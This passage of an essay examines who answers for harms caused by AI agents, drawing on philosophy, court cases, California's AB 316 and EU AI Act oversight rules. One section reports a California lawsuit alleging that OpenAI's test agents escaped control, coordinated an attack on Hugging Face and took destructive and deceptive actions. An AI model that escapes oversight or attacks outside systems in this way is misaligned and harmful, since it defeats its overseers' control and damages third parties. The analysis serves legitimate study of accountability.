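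Baum and colleagues propose that the leader do much of the oversight before the agent starts. The leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask a person. Afterwards the leader reads the records, looks for patterns and revises the document. In the student's case, the leader would see from the records that the document left out mentoring, which the leader cares about. A human secretary might have learned this from working in the group, but an agent may need it written down.

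These duties also determine what the leader must answer for later. If the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, the leader owes the affected colleague an answer, because protecting confidential work was part of the leader's job. It doesn't matter much whether the leader could have foreseen that particular message. The answer could be a justification, an excuse or an apology. The leader deserves blame only if it isn't good enough, for example because nobody had read the records for months.

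Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, by analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't require fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Maximilian Kiener, a co-author of the paper, replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. A manager may have had no chance to recognise a forged invoice on the day it arrived, but could have responded to the general danger of forged invoices months before by setting a lower limit for new suppliers.

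This reply challenges Matthias's first premise. Matthias describes two things people mean by responsibility: being able to explain oneself when asked, and being a proper target of reactions such as resentment or praise. Unpredictable behaviour may well make resentment unfair, but the person who set up the agent can still explain what they did to prevent harm.

Baum and colleagues think the result is too many responsible people rather than too few. They write that responsibility is "not a pie", meaning that more than one party can be fully answerable for the same harm. The leader may have to answer for the instructions and the supplier for the software.

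Baum and colleagues give a good reply to the claim that nobody has to answer, but it may not satisfy someone who wants to know whom to blame. When everyone took proper precautions, there is still nobody to blame. Baum and colleagues would accept this, and they treat compensation as a separate question. They also acknowledge that the documents could create an appearance of control with little actual control.

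Their account also covers only one person overseeing one or more agents, and they say that extending it to several overseers or an institution would need more work. This limit matters to a finance department because the invoice agent has an owner, a manager and a supplier, as well as a firm that employs two of them. The department could still use the test they propose and ask, after a bad payment, whether its precautions were adequate to its job, rather than whether anyone foresaw that payment.

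### Judging conduct without looking for a mind

Many laws depend on what someone intended, which raises the question of whether courts must decide if an AI agent has intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) examine this question in contract, agency and criminal law. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they argue that the problem dissolves "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically." Courts cannot observe a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct. They also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds of their own.

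Ayres and Balkin think that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that a firm might therefore avoid a rule that applies only to intentional acts if it has software do the work. They propose two remedies, both of which hold people and companies liable rather than the program. A court could treat the program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, or it could ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care.

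They also hold that replacing a person with an AI agent should not reduce the care a firm owes. If a careful clerk would have phoned a supplier about its new bank account, the firm can't defend itself by saying that its agent doesn't make phone calls. Where the law demands the highest standard of care, as it does of people who manage money for others, the same standard should apply when software does the job.

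The law often protects people who meant no harm, and Ayres and Balkin argue that the main reason is human freedom. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. A looser rule could frighten people out of saying things that are true and useful. Software can't be frightened, so this reason for considering intentions doesn't apply to it. But fear of liability might lead its developers to withdraw a useful product. This is a reason to require reasonable care from them instead of making them pay for every false statement, and Ayres and Balkin recommend that standard for defamation.

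Lawyers sometimes express reasonable care as a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. This is close to the sum that a security team would do before locking suppliers' bank details. A firm that had done the sum, found that the lock was worth having and not installed it would be in a weak position in court.

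Under an objective standard, a sincere mistake is a poor excuse. A manager may believe that the agent notices every duplicate invoice, but a court would ask whether a reasonable department would have tested the agent.

### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows how little a tribunal may need to know about an AI system. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that said they couldn't apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

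In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" phrase is the tribunal's reading of a brief argument by an airline employee, though news reports often present it as Air Canada's own words.

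The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. The tribunal also thought it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal decided the case without knowing what kind of system the chatbot was, because Air Canada gave it no information about this. The airline was liable for its software's mistake only if Moffatt could show that it owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that reasonable reliance on the information had caused a loss. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

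A small-claims decision like this doesn't bind other courts, and the airline prepared its case badly. It relied on contract terms that it never gave to the tribunal. A firm with better lawyers might have pointed to a clear warning beside the chatbot, which might have made the outcome less certain.

### A supplier as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected each time. Workday replied that it was not the employer.

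In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed. The judge found it plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it their traditional job of screening and rejecting applicants. The judge distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does when it sorts a list. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too.

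In the judge's reasoning, the employer's agent is Workday, a company that can appear in court and pay damages, although people sometimes describe the case as making the software the agent. The software's discretion matters because it shows how much of the decision the employers handed over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

The reasoning shows that a supplier may be answerable for decisions made with its product, even when the customer is too. But it comes from employment law, so a finance department can't assume it would cover a dispute over invoices.

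### California's ban on blaming autonomous AI

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316) bars defendants in certain civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), and the law firm Baker Botts reports that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

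The table applies the law to a supplier in California that sues the firm after its invoice agent sends a payment to a fraudster.

| What the firm might argue | Does AB 316 rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The agent changed the payment details by itself | Yes |
| The supplier would have lost the money anyway | No, this concerns causation |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of mistake | No, this concerns foreseeability |
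| The company that made the agent was also at fault | No, this concerns the fault of others |

The law may have changed little so far. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the autonomy defence. Companies had fought AI cases on other grounds, such as freedom of speech. Supporters did not want to wait decades for the courts to settle whether the defence was valid.

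TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that the bill risked making companies liable for any harm involving AI, however careful they had been. The final text largely addresses this objection because it keeps the defences of causation and foreseeability, and a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong.

A harder problem is that a firm may use the same facts to make a different argument. If it can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, it can argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen what the agent did. Foreseeability is still a better question for a court, because answering it involves examining what the firm knew and tested.

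### California's case against OpenAI

Foreseeability is central to the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

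California is suing OpenAI under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state also alleges OpenAI told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing, then failed to cooperate with the state's investigation.

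Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." This is the tool view of who must answer. But the complaint also describes the models much as the insider view would, as systems that often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to finish their tasks. The two views are compatible here, because the more clearly OpenAI knew that its models pursued the wrong goals, the harder it is for the company to claim that the attack was a surprise.

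OpenAI's reply could therefore help either side. A spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. If every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI could presumably have foreseen it. But if its precautions were as good as other labs', it may be able to argue that they were reasonable. The spokesperson also mentioned the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

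These are still allegations. Bonta repeated them in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was then less than a week old, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

If the case reaches judgment, much may depend on how precisely OpenAI had to foresee what happened. Hardly anyone could have predicted that hundreds of agents would coordinate an attack on that particular company, but it was much easier to predict that agents with hacking skills might attack someone if they got out. Matthias's argument is strong if responsibility requires foreseeing the specific attack, and weak otherwise.

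### What EU law asks of overseers

After a harm, a court usually asks whether somebody took enough care. The EU's AI Act specifies some of the required care in advance for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only matches invoices to orders would probably not count as high-risk, but the rules are still a useful model for a finance department.

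Article 14 applies mainly to providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As Baum and colleagues set out, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.

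The article also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The requirement applies especially when the system gives recommendations that people act on, such as an approval memo. But everyone in the cover-letter experiment noticed that the writing assistant made mistakes, and they still accepted some of its faulty suggestions. A provider might therefore put a warning on every screen without improving anyone's checking.

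Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A firm that gave one manager 300 memos a day would struggle to show that it had provided this support.

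Under the original Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A firm should check which timetable is in force before planning around these dates.

### Whether liability makes mistaken beliefs harmless

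If a firm has to pay for a loss regardless of what its staff believed, whether they think of the agent as a tool, a colleague or a threat matters less to the person who suffers the loss. Moffatt got the money back no matter what anyone at Air Canada thought a chatbot was.

It is less true for the firm. Suppose an extra check costs £10,000 a year and would prevent wrong payments that cost the firm £400 each. The check is worth having if it prevents more than 25 of them a year. If it would prevent 100 but the manager believes it would prevent five, the firm will skip the check and lose £40,000 in wrong payments. The law can determine what each mistake costs, but people in the department estimate how many there will be, and their estimate will be wrong if they are wrong about the agent.

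Liability also has no effect on mistakes that give nobody a reason to sue. If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier is unlikely to complain. The firm loses its own money and, depending on the contract, may recover none of it from the company that made the agent. Many of an invoice agent's errors are probably of this kind.

Even when somebody sues, the firm pays and the manager may never hear about it. The experiment on "AI employees" gives some indirect evidence that the law alone doesn't determine how people check work, because the label led some managers to ask for more reviews without changing who would be liable. The task was an exercise, so real liability might have made the managers more careful. But managers who approve real invoices often have little personal liability either.

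Having to pay large or repeated claims probably makes a firm look for the cause, and insurers may demand better checks. Small claims are less likely to have this effect. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The admission came a year before the tribunal's decision, and it came because a customer had kept a screenshot. Passengers who got the same advice and didn't complain would have received nothing.

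Article 26 goes further than ordinary liability because it requires the deployer of a high-risk system to choose people to oversee it, but it can't ensure that they notice a wrong bank account. The finance department could ask the firm's lawyers which losses the firm would have to bear, then list for each one who is supposed to catch the mistake, what documents they will see and how much time they will have. If the only person listed for "payment to a false account" is a manager who sees only the agent's memo, nobody is in a position to prevent the mistake, even though the firm knows who will pay for it.
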